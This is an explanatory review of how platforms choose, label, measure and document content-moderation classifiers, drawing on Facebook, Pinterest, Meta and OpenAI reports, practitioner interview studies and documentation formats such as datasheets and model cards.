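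Labellers are stricter with group A than with group B, reporting group A's posts on weaker evidence. They demand much more evidence before reporting a post by group C than one by group A, but comparing error rates alone would miss this difference because the two groups' rates are identical.

The model's two normal curves will fit badly, and its estimates will be wrong, if some posts are obviously harmless, some obviously violating and others ambiguous. A low *d*′ is also hard to interpret, because labellers may be struggling with difficult posts or rushing through posts about people they don't care about. The team could not analyse some groups because it lacked data on who belonged to them.

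The method also does not test whether the chosen label measures the right thing. Bakalar and colleagues cite Jacobs and Wallach's argument that developers should examine what they use as a label, but treat that question as outside their paper's scope. In the health-care example, this kind of check could confirm that hospitals had recorded costs accurately for Black and white patients without revealing that cost was a poor measure of need.

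The harassment system in the paper is an illustration, and Bakalar and colleagues publish no measurements from Facebook's real classifiers or labellers. They suggest that if labellers are too strict or too lenient, the company could give them incentives to adjust, or review the guidelines and how it selects labellers. They do not report a case in which Facebook did either.

### Pinterest's expert-labelled set

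OpenAI's audits and Facebook's estimates both treat experts' labels as correct. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform maintains a collection of such labels, called the Golden Set, to test all other labellers. The paper's main example is adult content.

Candidates for the set include posts that users have reported and samples that Pinterest took to estimate prevalence. A model uses each candidate's image to estimate how likely it is to belong to the existing set, and the experts label the candidates with the lowest estimates. Pinterest also sorts images into 256 visual clusters and measures the share of clusters that the set covers. A set with images from 192 clusters, for example, has 75% coverage.

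The set contains many rare and borderline cases by design, and its adult content section is balanced between violations and harmless images. Precision on this set is therefore a poor estimate of precision on the site.

Pinterest compares labellers with one another as well as with the experts. Low agreement between labellers suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed. If labellers agree with one another but not with the experts, they have probably misunderstood the policy in the same way and need retraining on that point.

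The table shows some of the results for adult content, as differences in percentage points from a single non-expert reviewer. The "balanced" and "cautious" prompts are two versions of the instructions, with the cautious one written to minimise false positives.

| Labeller | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +2.5 | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.4 |
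| GPT-5, balanced prompt | −8.2 | +13.5 | +16.5 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5, cautious prompt | −1.0 | −10.3 | −0.5 | −6.8 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | −10.9 | +9.0 | +20.0 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | −19.8 | +22.5 | +47.7 | −0.5 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that language models are about as good as one non-expert reviewer, though not as good as the experts. The F1 scores mostly support this, but the models and people made different mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro found many more violations than the reviewer but also wrongly flagged far more harmless images. All eight combinations of model and prompt that Pinterest tested scored lower than the reviewer on informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate. GPT-5's recall also differed by almost 24 points between the two versions of the prompt.

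Pinterest does not publish the reviewer's own scores, but in the table's source data another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a recall 22.6 points above the reviewer's. Since recall can't exceed 100%, the reviewer must have missed more than a fifth of the violations in the set. Many of these were probably hard cases, so reviewers may do better on ordinary posts.

When a policy changes, experts relabel the Golden Set under the new one, and Pinterest compares the old and new labels to see which kinds of content the change affects. It then tests reviewers and models against the new labels. Pinterest could compare labelling vendors in the same way, but Tian and colleagues publish no results for vendors.

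Pinterest has switched from three reviewers to language models for estimating prevalence, which made labelling more than 30 times cheaper and ten times faster. To check that quality doesn't decline, the company tests the system on the newest items in the Golden Set, which may reveal problems with new kinds of content. It also repeats an old test with the same model, prompt and images, where any significant change would point to a technical fault. Tian and colleagues do not report how the switch affected the prevalence estimates. The effect can't be inferred from the table either, because its scores for individual models don't represent the combinations that Pinterest uses in production.

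### Meta's labelling bottleneck

Expert labels take a long time to produce. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, written by Meta staff, gives a typical timetable:

1. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard.
2. They train expert reviewers, which usually takes a couple of months.
3. The reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week.
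4. Many labels need several rounds of review and correction, each of which adds several weeks.

Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand therefore takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. When the policy changes, developers may have to redo some of this work.

The Meta researchers tried using reinforcement learning so that they would need fewer labels. The model writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict matches the expert label. On three moderation tasks, which the paper does not identify, models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models trained conventionally on tens of thousands.

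In one test, 61 examples were enough to match conventional training on the full dataset, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site that covered the paper. The researchers started with 677 examples and ran the model on each one several times. They kept the 61 on which its outputs conflicted, and dropped 540 that it always got right and 76 that it always got wrong.

The researchers suspected that the examples the model always got wrong destabilised training, and the model improved without them. But some of these may have been posts where Meta's policy differs from the model's default classification. Dropping them would then remove the examples most useful for teaching the model the policy. A test set with few such posts would not show the resulting loss of accuracy.

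When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct verdicts, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Factual errors became less frequent, but largely because the model made fewer factual statements. In response, the researchers added rewards for adequate length and for reasoning that followed the policy.

### Meta's higher thresholds and their results

The threshold change that Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 was part of a wider reduction in automated enforcement. In a video transcribed by Tech Policy Press, he said that Meta's filters had looked for every kind of violation but would now focus on illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. Truth on the Market (2025), a law and economics blog, quotes him as calling the higher threshold "a trade-off" that would lead Meta to catch fewer violations.

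Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company then raised thresholds, required several layers of review for some removals, and switched off error-prone systems while it worked on them. The report does not give the old or new thresholds. Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 had been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. It said it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

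A company can reduce its mistakes just by removing less. If a site goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 removals with 75 mistakes, it halves its mistakes, but its precision stays at 85%. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, while the number of items it acted against for bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. These figures are not limited to the United States, so they can't show how much of the drop in American mistakes came from removing less.

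Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more informative here. Meta first published it in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. By the end of June 2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), part of its latest set, *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026). If Meta measured precision the same way throughout, its removals have become somewhat more accurate since December 2024. However, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclose a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

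Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of items.

Higher thresholds should leave more violations on the site. Meta says prevalence has stayed about the same for most types of violation, but not for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

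| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes to reviewers' training and workflow |
| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
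| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence of violent content roughly tripled in a year and a half, partly because of how reviewers labelled the samples, so users may not have seen three times as much of it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in this category before the threshold change to better training for labellers. The reports do not compare old and new labels for the same sample, so the effect of the higher thresholds is unknown.

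Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* says the company was "spinning the changes as a victory". The rise was small but in the direction Zuckerberg had predicted.

Language models have since made the figures harder to interpret. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But in March 2026 Meta had announced that it would also start using AI tools to measure prevalence in its next reports. If the enforcement and measurement tools miss the same kinds of images, those images will stay on the site and won't count towards prevalence.

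### How far outsiders can check these accounts

The companies disclose different things about their choices, and each leaves out information that an outsider would need to repeat the measurements.

| Company | Concept and guidelines | Data | Metric | Changes after errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Short definitions of each category | A public test set, but no production texts | AUPRC for each category | Extra examples to break false associations |
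| Facebook in 2021 | An illustrative harassment policy | No production data | Prevalence at the threshold and labellers' strictness | Suggestions only |
| Pinterest | Policy area named, but not its text | No images, and no figure for the size of the Golden Set | Scores relative to one reviewer | Revised prompts |
| Meta since 2025 | Published Community Standards | No samples behind the estimates | Precision and prevalence | Higher thresholds, and some systems switched off |

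Companies that publish may also be unusual. Bakalar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that few companies or governments had been willing to share how they made their systems fair. A team whose classifier failed badly has less reason to write a paper about it, so published accounts probably make the industry look more careful than it is.

Another limitation is that the companies rely on their own labels. Meta writes the rules, trains the reviewers and decides which removals were correct. It acknowledges that labellers make mistakes, and says that two people may review a sample, with a third to settle disagreements. This helps with careless errors, but if Meta's reviewers and classifiers apply the rules in the same wrong way, the company will count some wrongful removals as correct. Its precision figure also covers most enforcement actions, not all, and Meta does not say how accurate the rest are.

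Some statements are more credible because they don't benefit the company making them. OpenAI had little to gain by revealing that its classifier had treated "black women" as hateful, and Meta admitted that reducing mistakes had contributed to a rise in violent content. Pinterest's claim that language models match a human reviewer deserves more caution, since the company saves money by using them and its own table shows weaknesses that it left out of the claim.

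Outsiders can test some of OpenAI's claims because it released a labelled dataset and compared its classifier with Perspective on public collections. Each classifier tended to do better on data labelled using its own definitions. On hateful content in OpenAI's dataset, OpenAI's classifier had an AUPRC of 0.80 and Perspective 0.69. On Jigsaw's toxic comments, Perspective had 0.98 and OpenAI's classifier 0.93. But results on public data are a poor guide to performance on production traffic, as OpenAI found when it trained on public examples.

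Engadget and EMARKETER could only compare numbers Meta had already published. To check whether 91% of Facebook's removals are correct, an outsider would need a random sample of the removed posts, which the public can no longer see.

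## What practitioners say in interviews and fieldwork

Companies mostly write about classifiers that worked well enough to use, and they rarely explain why a team chose one concept over another or which ideas it dropped. Some researchers have interviewed the people who make these choices, or worked beside them. Only one of these studies focuses on content moderation. The others cover people who build models for car finance, hospitals and schools, or who label images, but these people also have to turn a vague idea into something a model can predict.

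### From "lead quality" to a credit score

For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas studied data scientists at an American e-commerce and media company. One of the researchers worked there for six months in 2017, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. The main case is a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor or limited credit histories, and sells these "leads" to car dealers.

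CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The target then changed in several steps:

1. Staff agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, which they took to mean that the person could get a loan through that dealer.
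2. Dealers had different approval processes, so the task became predicting which dealer was most likely to finance each person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists had too little to learn from.
3. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence approval. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, so the team wanted a model to predict the rest.
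4. The scores came as ranges, and suppliers divided the scale differently. Business analysts believed that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team reduced the task to predicting whether a score was above or below 500.

Many people had scores between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cut-off, and for them the models did little better than a coin flip. Free tax data by postcode did not help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

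The changes also affected which borrowers would benefit. Suppose a woman has a credit score of 480, and one dealer has often financed people like her. CarCorp would send her details to that dealer under the matching version, but would class her as a bad lead under the credit-score version, and perhaps no dealer would see her details. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching is fairer, because a model that learned from dealers' past decisions could also repeat their biases. They report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of the system. Cost, business needs and the available data had much more influence on the target.

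A moderation team could go through similar steps. Suppose it wants to detect comments that drive people away from a site, but has no record of why users left. It might try to predict user reports instead, find there are too few, and switch to moderators' past removals. The classifier would then learn moderators' habits, although the team might still describe its purpose as keeping people in the conversation.

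### Five criteria and five ways to change the target

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, asked whether data scientists elsewhere work this way. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is at hand. In late 2023 they interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, for about an hour each. Participants described a past project and then chose a target for an imaginary model, such as one that identifies students who are "academically at-risk". The researchers then showed them how well models could predict each possible target and asked them to reconsider.

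Participants balanced five criteria. They wanted a target that captured the concept (validity) and that a model could predict accurately. They also wanted it to be simple enough to explain and maintain, usable at other institutions, and feasible with the data and staff time available. When a target failed one of these criteria, they used one of five strategies to change it.

| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
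|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a target or metric from a similar project | Predicting a college grade average above 3.0, because other admissions projects had done so |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes into one target | Comparing grades with test scores to measure "academic work ethic" |
| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Predicting kidney problems instead of heart problems as a complication of diabetes |
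| Bridging | Uses a cheap measure and checks it against a better but scarcer one | Estimating reading ability from an early lesson in maths software, and checking the estimates against the few available test scores |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition of the same outcome | Revising the rules for identifying animal diseases 20 to 30 times with vets |

The "work ethic" measure was a subtraction:

Work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores.

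A student with a predicted average of 3.4 and an actual average of 2.9 would score −0.5. The data scientist who devised the score noticed that low-scoring students in an introductory class were more willing to copy homework, and the scores also matched later dropout and graduation. These checks are encouraging, but a student might also get lower grades than expected because of illness or a part-time job.

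The diabetes researcher switched from predicting heart problems to predicting kidney problems because kidney problems were easier to predict. But the model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the new outcome, so its success may have meant little. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a prediction method. They would have been more concerned if the model had been intended for use in a clinic.

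Reusing a standard metric can also cause problems. One participant's team built software to mark essays from 1 to 6 and judged it by quadratic weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement in essay scoring. The model that did best on this metric never gave a 6, and some students rewrote their essays 30 to 60 times trying to get one. The team switched to a metric that balanced accuracy against giving students some chance of a 6.

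Participants were stricter about predictive performance than about validity. One went ahead with a project only if the model's ROC AUC reached 0.7, but several accepted a target of doubtful validity if it was simpler or cheaper. Guerdan and colleagues think this is probably because predictive performance is easy to express as one number.

Good predictions can also distract from a bad choice of data. A participant building a model to detect coeliac disease found that it predicted test results well. But doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The participant could not fix this and dropped the project. A harassment classifier trained only on reported posts has the same weakness.

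The interviews cannot show how common these practices are. If one data scientist in ten used a sixth strategy, a random sample of 15 would include no one who used it about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). The researchers also recruited people through their professional networks, so the sample was not random.

### Platforms that start from a policy

Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023) interviewed social media platforms of different sizes, moderation vendors and industry experts for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Their paper, *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, combines and anonymises the answers, so readers cannot link a practice to a company. It refers to "most" or "some" platforms instead of giving counts.

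At large platforms, policy teams write the community guidelines. A classifier project usually begins when they add or change a policy. Data scientists then gather labelled examples, and policy staff keep working with the engineers to make the model fit the policy's definition more closely. Platforms and vendors employ trained labellers and consult specialists such as psychologists. Most rely on in-house moderators to check their classifiers, because moderators' labels follow the policy more closely than users' feedback does. Some smaller companies check performance only every few weeks or months, and sometimes the data scientists do the labelling themselves.

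Platforms said it was hard to define a particular harm precisely in a policy. Most therefore run each post through many systems that tag what they find, and separate rules determine whether the post is blocked or sent for review. For example, one system might detect threats and another quotations, and a rule might block threats unless they are quoted. Part of the platform's concept of harassment would then be in that rule, and someone who read only the labelling guidelines for the threat detector would miss it.

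The interviewees also differed on whether to keep a fixed reference dataset. Some platforms curate "golden datasets" for a particular policy, while others treat violation as "a moving goalpost". Large platforms often train on a changing, filtered selection of live posts. Retraining intervals ranged from an hour to a year and were shortest where content changes quickly, as with spam.

A team can combine the two approaches, as Pinterest does by repeating old tests and adding new items to its Golden Set. But a team can keep a fixed set only if its rules on deleting data allow it to store the old posts.

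Platforms and vendors generally aimed for scores of about 95% on metrics such as F1, but some used models that scored in the 70s. Winder and colleagues warn that a company can make its results look better by changing what counts as success. Most systems have an "unsure" category for posts that go to human review. A company could widen this category during testing and claim a perfect result, even though it would never have enough moderators to review all those posts.

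### Labellers who ask what the client wants

Labellers at outside companies usually have less contact with the people who chose the concept. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two image-labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They held 24 interviews with labellers, managers and staff at a Berlin company that uses labelled images.

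In Buenos Aires, labellers took questions to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, then to quality assurance staff and finally to the client. One reviewer remembered being certain she had understood a task until the client rejected her work. She concluded that she "had been wrong all along". When asked to define quality, people at both companies and managers elsewhere described it in similar terms, as doing what the client expects.

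Labellers in Sofia received brief instructions from a client for labelling faces by sex, age and ethnicity. They had to choose from seven ethnicities, including "Caucasian", "Japanese" and "Latino", and decide from a photograph whether someone was over 65. The labeller who managed the project called the work easy and said nobody had asked him a question about it. A client who heard of no problems might assume the categories were sound. Many of the labellers spoke limited English, the language of the interviews, so their short answers may have left out doubts they could have expressed in their own language.

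Even when labellers could choose the categories, they tried to guess what the client wanted. A potential client asked the Buenos Aires company to count vehicles at a petrol station and left the classification to the team. The labellers wondered whether to count SUVs as cars and whether ambulances needed their own category. A quality analyst said the team tried to imagine what the client would value most.

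Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, extended this research to three online labour platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. They examined 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews, 41 of them with workers. They argue that the instructions impose the client's view of the data, and that poverty and dependence on the work leave workers little choice but to follow them. Interfaces and performance measures limit workers further. For example, if a form offers seven ethnicities and no "other", a labeller who thinks none of them fits cannot record that.

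Labellers see far more examples than the people who write the instructions. If they notice that a rule produces absurd results and do not feel free to question it, the client loses a chance to correct the rule. This applies even to a platform that uses prescriptive labelling, which requires labellers to put their own opinions aside and apply the written policy. Miceli and colleagues accept that standardising labels is not harmful in itself.

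### Improvising within limits

In most of these cases, business needs and the available data narrowed the concept before anyone trained the final model. CarCorp wanted to keep its dealers and had few records of their decisions. The labelling companies wanted to keep their clients. The platforms in the Ofcom study are a partial exception, because they began with a policy and often had more data than they could use. Guerdan and colleagues expect that social media companies may work differently from schools and hospitals. But violations are rare and expert labels are slow to produce, as OpenAI and Meta found, so a platform with billions of posts can still lack the examples it needs.

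None of the studies measured how these choices affected a classifier's errors. To do so for CarCorp, researchers would have had to build both the matching model and the credit-score model and compare which people got loans. Fieldwork can reveal that a team considered an alternative and why they abandoned it, which no test of the finished model would uncover.

The interviews also took place between 2017 and 2023 and do not cover teams that put their policy in a language model's prompt. Such a team can try out a new definition by editing the prompt, so its choice of concept may depend less on the available data.

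Researchers disagree about how much improvisation to allow. Wallach and colleagues want developers to define a concept explicitly before building anything to measure it. Guerdan and colleagues reply that data scientists can rarely collect the data this requires, and often understand the problem only after working with the data they have. But Guerdan and colleagues also saw participants lower their standards for validity to get a simpler or more accurate model. They suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion at the start and abandon the project if no target meets every minimum.

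For example, a team building a harassment classifier could require its labels to match the policy staff's judgement on at least 85% of a sample of posts. If user reports matched on only 75%, the team could not use them as labels, even if a model predicted them well. It could still try moderators' removals, alone or combined with user reports.

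## Recording the choices: documentation formats and studies of their use

An overseer, such as an auditor, a regulator or a colleague from another department, can check whether a team kept to its minimum standards only if the team wrote them down before it saw the results. Most of the other choices are also hard to work out from a finished classifier. Nobody can tell from its scores which definitions the team rejected, which version of the guidelines the labellers followed, or which search terms produced the training posts.

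### What a record has to contain

The team should record the concept's definition, its proxy, and the alternatives the team rejected, with reasons. If a classifier doesn't flag a user who follows someone from forum to forum, an overseer needs the list of rejected alternatives to tell whether the model failed or the team decided to leave such behaviour out.

The guidelines need version numbers and dates, and each label needs the version number the labeller used. Otherwise, labels that were correct under an old rule will look like mistakes under the new one. If a language model applies the policy directly, the prompt genealogy that Palla and colleagues propose can serve the same purpose.

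The record should also state who the labellers were, how the team trained them, how many judged each post, and how often they agreed before anyone settled their disagreements. Labellers who often agree may still share a misunderstanding, as Geiger, Yu and colleagues note in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2020), so the overseer also needs the guidelines and, ideally, a comparison between the labels and the judgements of policy staff. For the training data, the team should give the number of posts from each source and the search terms, because each way of finding posts turns up some kinds of abuse more than others.

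*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommends that developers list all the main error rates and explain which ones they prioritised. For example, people who run a surveillance system may care most about misses, while the people it watches may care more about false alarms. The figures also need sample sizes. Suppose a team requires precision of at least 80% and reports 83%. The 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 85% if the team checked 1,000 flagged posts, but about 73% to 93% if it checked only 60, in which case the classifier may well fall short of the minimum.

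Finally, the team should list the errors it knows about and the groups or languages it has not tested.

### A record for the harassment classifier

The table gives an invented record for the discussion site's classifier.

| Part of the record | Entry | What an overseer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Abusive wording aimed at a person, judged one comment at a time. Rejected on 12 January: repeated unwanted contact (the model sees only single comments) and comments that drive people away (no data on why users left). | Whether the classifier ignores stalking by mistake or by design |
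| Guidelines | Version 1, 2 February: all quoted abuse is a violation. Version 2, 9 March: quoted abuse is acceptable if the author is reporting it or asking for help. Of 12,000 training comments, 3,000 still have version 1 labels. | Which rule the labellers applied to a particular comment |
| Labellers | Twelve trained moderators, two per comment, with a third to settle disagreements. Agreement corrected for chance: 0.71. Policy staff agreed with the final label on 88% of 500 random comments. | Whether the labels met the team's 85% minimum |
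| Training data | 4,000 random comments, 5,000 past removals and 3,000 comments from a keyword search (list attached). 94% are in English. | Which kinds of abuse the model had little chance to learn |
| Metric and threshold | Metric chosen on 2 March: highest recall with precision of at least 80%. Test on 23 March: a threshold of 0.92 gives 83% precision (1,000 flags checked) and 50% recall. Rejected: 0.70, with 45% precision and 80% recall. | Whether the team knew how much harassment it would leave up |
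| Known errors | Flags 30 of 200 harmless comments that quote abuse. No tests in Portuguese. | Whether the team knew of a fault before users complained |

Suppose in April the classifier removes a comment in which a woman quotes a threat and asks whether to call the police. An overseer with only the comment, its score and the current policy could conclude that the removal was a mistake. With the record, they could also see that the team knew before launch that the classifier flagged 15% of harmless comments quoting abuse, and that a quarter of the training labels followed the old rule. The old labels are a likely cause. To test this, the team could relabel those 3,000 comments, retrain the model with several seeds, and run it on the same 200 comments.

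Another user might complain that someone keeps sending her polite but unwanted messages. The overseer would see in the record that the team had excluded this behaviour from the concept, so retraining on more labels of the same kind would not help.

An overseer would still have to verify the entries, for instance by having people label a fresh sample of flagged comments.

### What the existing formats cover

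Researchers have proposed several standard formats for such records. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a format for language datasets, and the Tech Policy Lab (2021) at the University of Washington published a second version after a workshop on the first. Mitchell and colleagues' model cards are one- or two-page records that accompany a trained model. Partnership on AI, which develops shared practices for responsible AI, collects questions from all three formats and several others in its *ABOUT ML Reference Document*.

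| Format | Concept | Labelling guidelines | Training data | Metric and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Purpose of the dataset | General description of the labelling | Sources, sampling method, gaps and errors | Left out |
| Data statements, version 2 | Reasons for selecting the texts | Labellers' demographics, but no section on their instructions | Language varieties, speakers and source datasets | Left out |
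| Model cards | Intended and unsuitable uses | Left to the dataset's documentation | Less detail if the data are proprietary | Both, with reasons |
| ABOUT ML | Motivation | A section on "judgement calls", but none on guidelines | Collection, processing and composition | Evaluation, plus the model card questions |

None of these formats has a section for definitions that a team considered and rejected. A team that used a datasheet and a model card together would document most of its choices about the training data and the metric, but could still leave out its labelling instructions and how far its labellers agreed. This is because Mitchell and colleagues expect the dataset's documentation to include both, while Gebru and colleagues have no separate question about either. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) deals more specifically with crowdsourced labelling and the identities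 of the labellers. Since it is a format for datasets, a developer would need another one for the classifier's metric and threshold.

Gebru and colleagues also warn that a datasheet is not meant to demonstrate construct validity, although it may contain enough information to reveal that validity is lacking. For example, if a datasheet for "harassment" data showed that every label came from user reports, a reader could see that the dataset leaves out abuse that nobody reported.

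One of the two example cards by Mitchell and colleagues describes Jigsaw's Perspective. It defines toxicity, compares two versions of the model, and states that the classifier is not intended for fully automated moderation. But it describes the training data only as a proprietary set of comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, with crowdsourced labels. A newspaper editor reading the card couldn't find out how labellers had treated quoted insults, or why Jigsaw had chosen toxicity over hate speech.

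Full documentation takes a lot of work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that datasheets have more than fifty questions. It includes full datasheets for three popular datasets, but uses a much shorter "data brief" for the rest of its survey because resources were limited. According to Winder and colleagues, the largest platforms deploy around a thousand new models a day, so nobody could answer fifty questions by hand for each one. Gebru and colleagues do not want software to fill in datasheets, because they want dataset creators to think about their choices. A platform could have people write the entries on the concept, guidelines and metric, which change less often, and have software add each model's training data and test results.

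Datasheets and model cards are well known. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that the papers proposing them have more than 2,000 citations each, and that Hugging Face has adopted model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset that lacks a datasheet. However, citations and recommendations do not show how often developers record the details that matter.

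### What research papers report about labels

Geiger and colleagues checked this in two samples of research papers. The 2020 study covered 164 papers, mostly preprints, about classifying Twitter data. In 74 of them, people had labelled new data. *“Garbage In, Garbage Out” Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) covered 200 papers drawn at random from about 26,000 across the sciences and humanities, all published from 2013 to 2018. In 45 of these, people had labelled new data, or the researchers could reasonably assume they had. The table shows how many of these papers reported each detail.

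| Detail in the paper | Twitter papers (74) | Papers from all fields (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the labellers were | 56 (76%) | 26 (58%) |
| Instructions with definitions or examples | 32 (43%) | 21 (47%) |
| How the labellers were trained | 11 (15%) | 7 (16%) |
| More than one labeller for some or all items | 37 (50%) | 6 (13%) |
| A measure of agreement | 26 (35%) | 3 (7%) |
| A link to the labelled data | 8 (11%) | 5 (11%) |

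In both samples, fewer than half the papers reported giving labellers definitions or examples. Most of the others did not say what instructions the labellers had, so a reader could not judge whether the labels matched the concept. Papers with several labellers per item more often reported agreement, with 26 of the 37 such Twitter papers giving a figure. In the later study, about two-thirds of the 45 papers answered fewer than half of the researchers' questions about labelling.

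Researchers may have carried out a step, such as training their labellers, and left it out of the paper to save space. In the later study, journal articles reported more than conference papers, which tend to be shorter. The samples are small and cover academic research, so the percentages can't be applied to platforms' internal records.

The audits also depended on human labelling. In the later study, all the labellers initially gave the same answer only 48% of the time, averaged across the questions. They usually disagreed because some had overlooked a detail that others had found, so the team discussed the disagreements and rechecked the papers. Rechecking makes it less likely that they missed information, and the large gaps in the table are unlikely to be their mistakes.

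Many developers need records of labelling that somebody else did. In the later study, 58 of the 103 papers that used human labels relied entirely on existing datasets. A guideline missing from one dataset's records can therefore affect many classifiers.

### Whether records change decisions

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face and reported "a moderate effect of model cards on model downloads". This is only indirect evidence that model cards lead to better decisions, because documentation might make a model more popular without helping anyone choose one that suits their site.

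Gebru and colleagues gave their questions to product teams at two large American technology firms and watched how some of them created datasheets. Teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers moved those questions into the sections on collecting and using data. They also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. This suggests that the design of a form influences what developers write, much as it influenced labellers in Kern and colleagues' experiment. But Gebru and colleagues do not report how many teams behaved this way or whether any team changed its dataset as a result.

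Neither they nor Mitchell and colleagues tested whether people made better decisions after reading a record, and Mitchell and colleagues left how people interpret and use model cards to future research. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same classifier and only one group the record. They would plant a fault, such as outdated labels for quoted abuse, and count how many people in each group found it. They would also need to count false alarms, because a long list of known errors could make reviewers suspicious of correct decisions.

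### Records written after the fact

A team can choose a metric because it makes a new classifier look good and invent a principled reason later. Suppose a new version is no better than the old one, and each of five metrics has a 10% chance of showing an improvement by luck. If the metrics were independent, the chance that at least one showed an improvement would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Real metrics are correlated, so the chance would be lower, but a team that picks its metric after seeing the scores still has several opportunities to find a flattering result.

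Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset creators read all the questions before collecting data and answer each group of questions at the relevant stage. A team could also store its entries in a system that keeps old versions, or send copies to someone outside the team. In the harassment record, the team named its metric three weeks before the test, so an overseer who trusted the dates could rule out that the team had chosen it based on the test results.

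A dated record can still be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues admit that a model card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. They doubt that standards will soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards, so they also recommend outside audits. Geiger and colleagues, who want better documentation, admit that they were tempted to leave out their own agreement figures because low figures would make readers less confident in the study.

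### Records that help evaders

Abusers could learn from a complete record which languages the team had not tested and which insults the classifier tends to miss. Many of the platforms that Winder and colleagues interviewed would not give details of their production systems because adversaries might exploit them. Companies also worry about disclosing trade secrets, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet could create legal risks for the organisation that produces it.

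A site can limit these risks by giving different readers different parts of the record. Users need to know the concept and the main guidelines to follow the rules. The site could share the exact threshold, the search terms and any weaknesses that let abuse through only with overseers who agree to keep them confidential.

Disclosing a classifier's wrongful flags is usually safer than disclosing its misses. If the site disclosed that its classifier often removes harmless comments quoting abuse, an abuser would gain little, while the woman in the example would have a good argument for her appeal. If it disclosed that the classifier misses threats in Portuguese, people could exploit the gap until the team fixed it. But keeping the gap secret would leave Portuguese speakers unaware that the site protects them less well.

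### Deleted training data

Platforms delete old data to protect users' privacy or comply with the law. Winder and colleagues point out that this can make it impossible to trace a classifier's errors. If users complain about a model, engineers may be able to work out which data it learned from, but a routine process may already have deleted that data.

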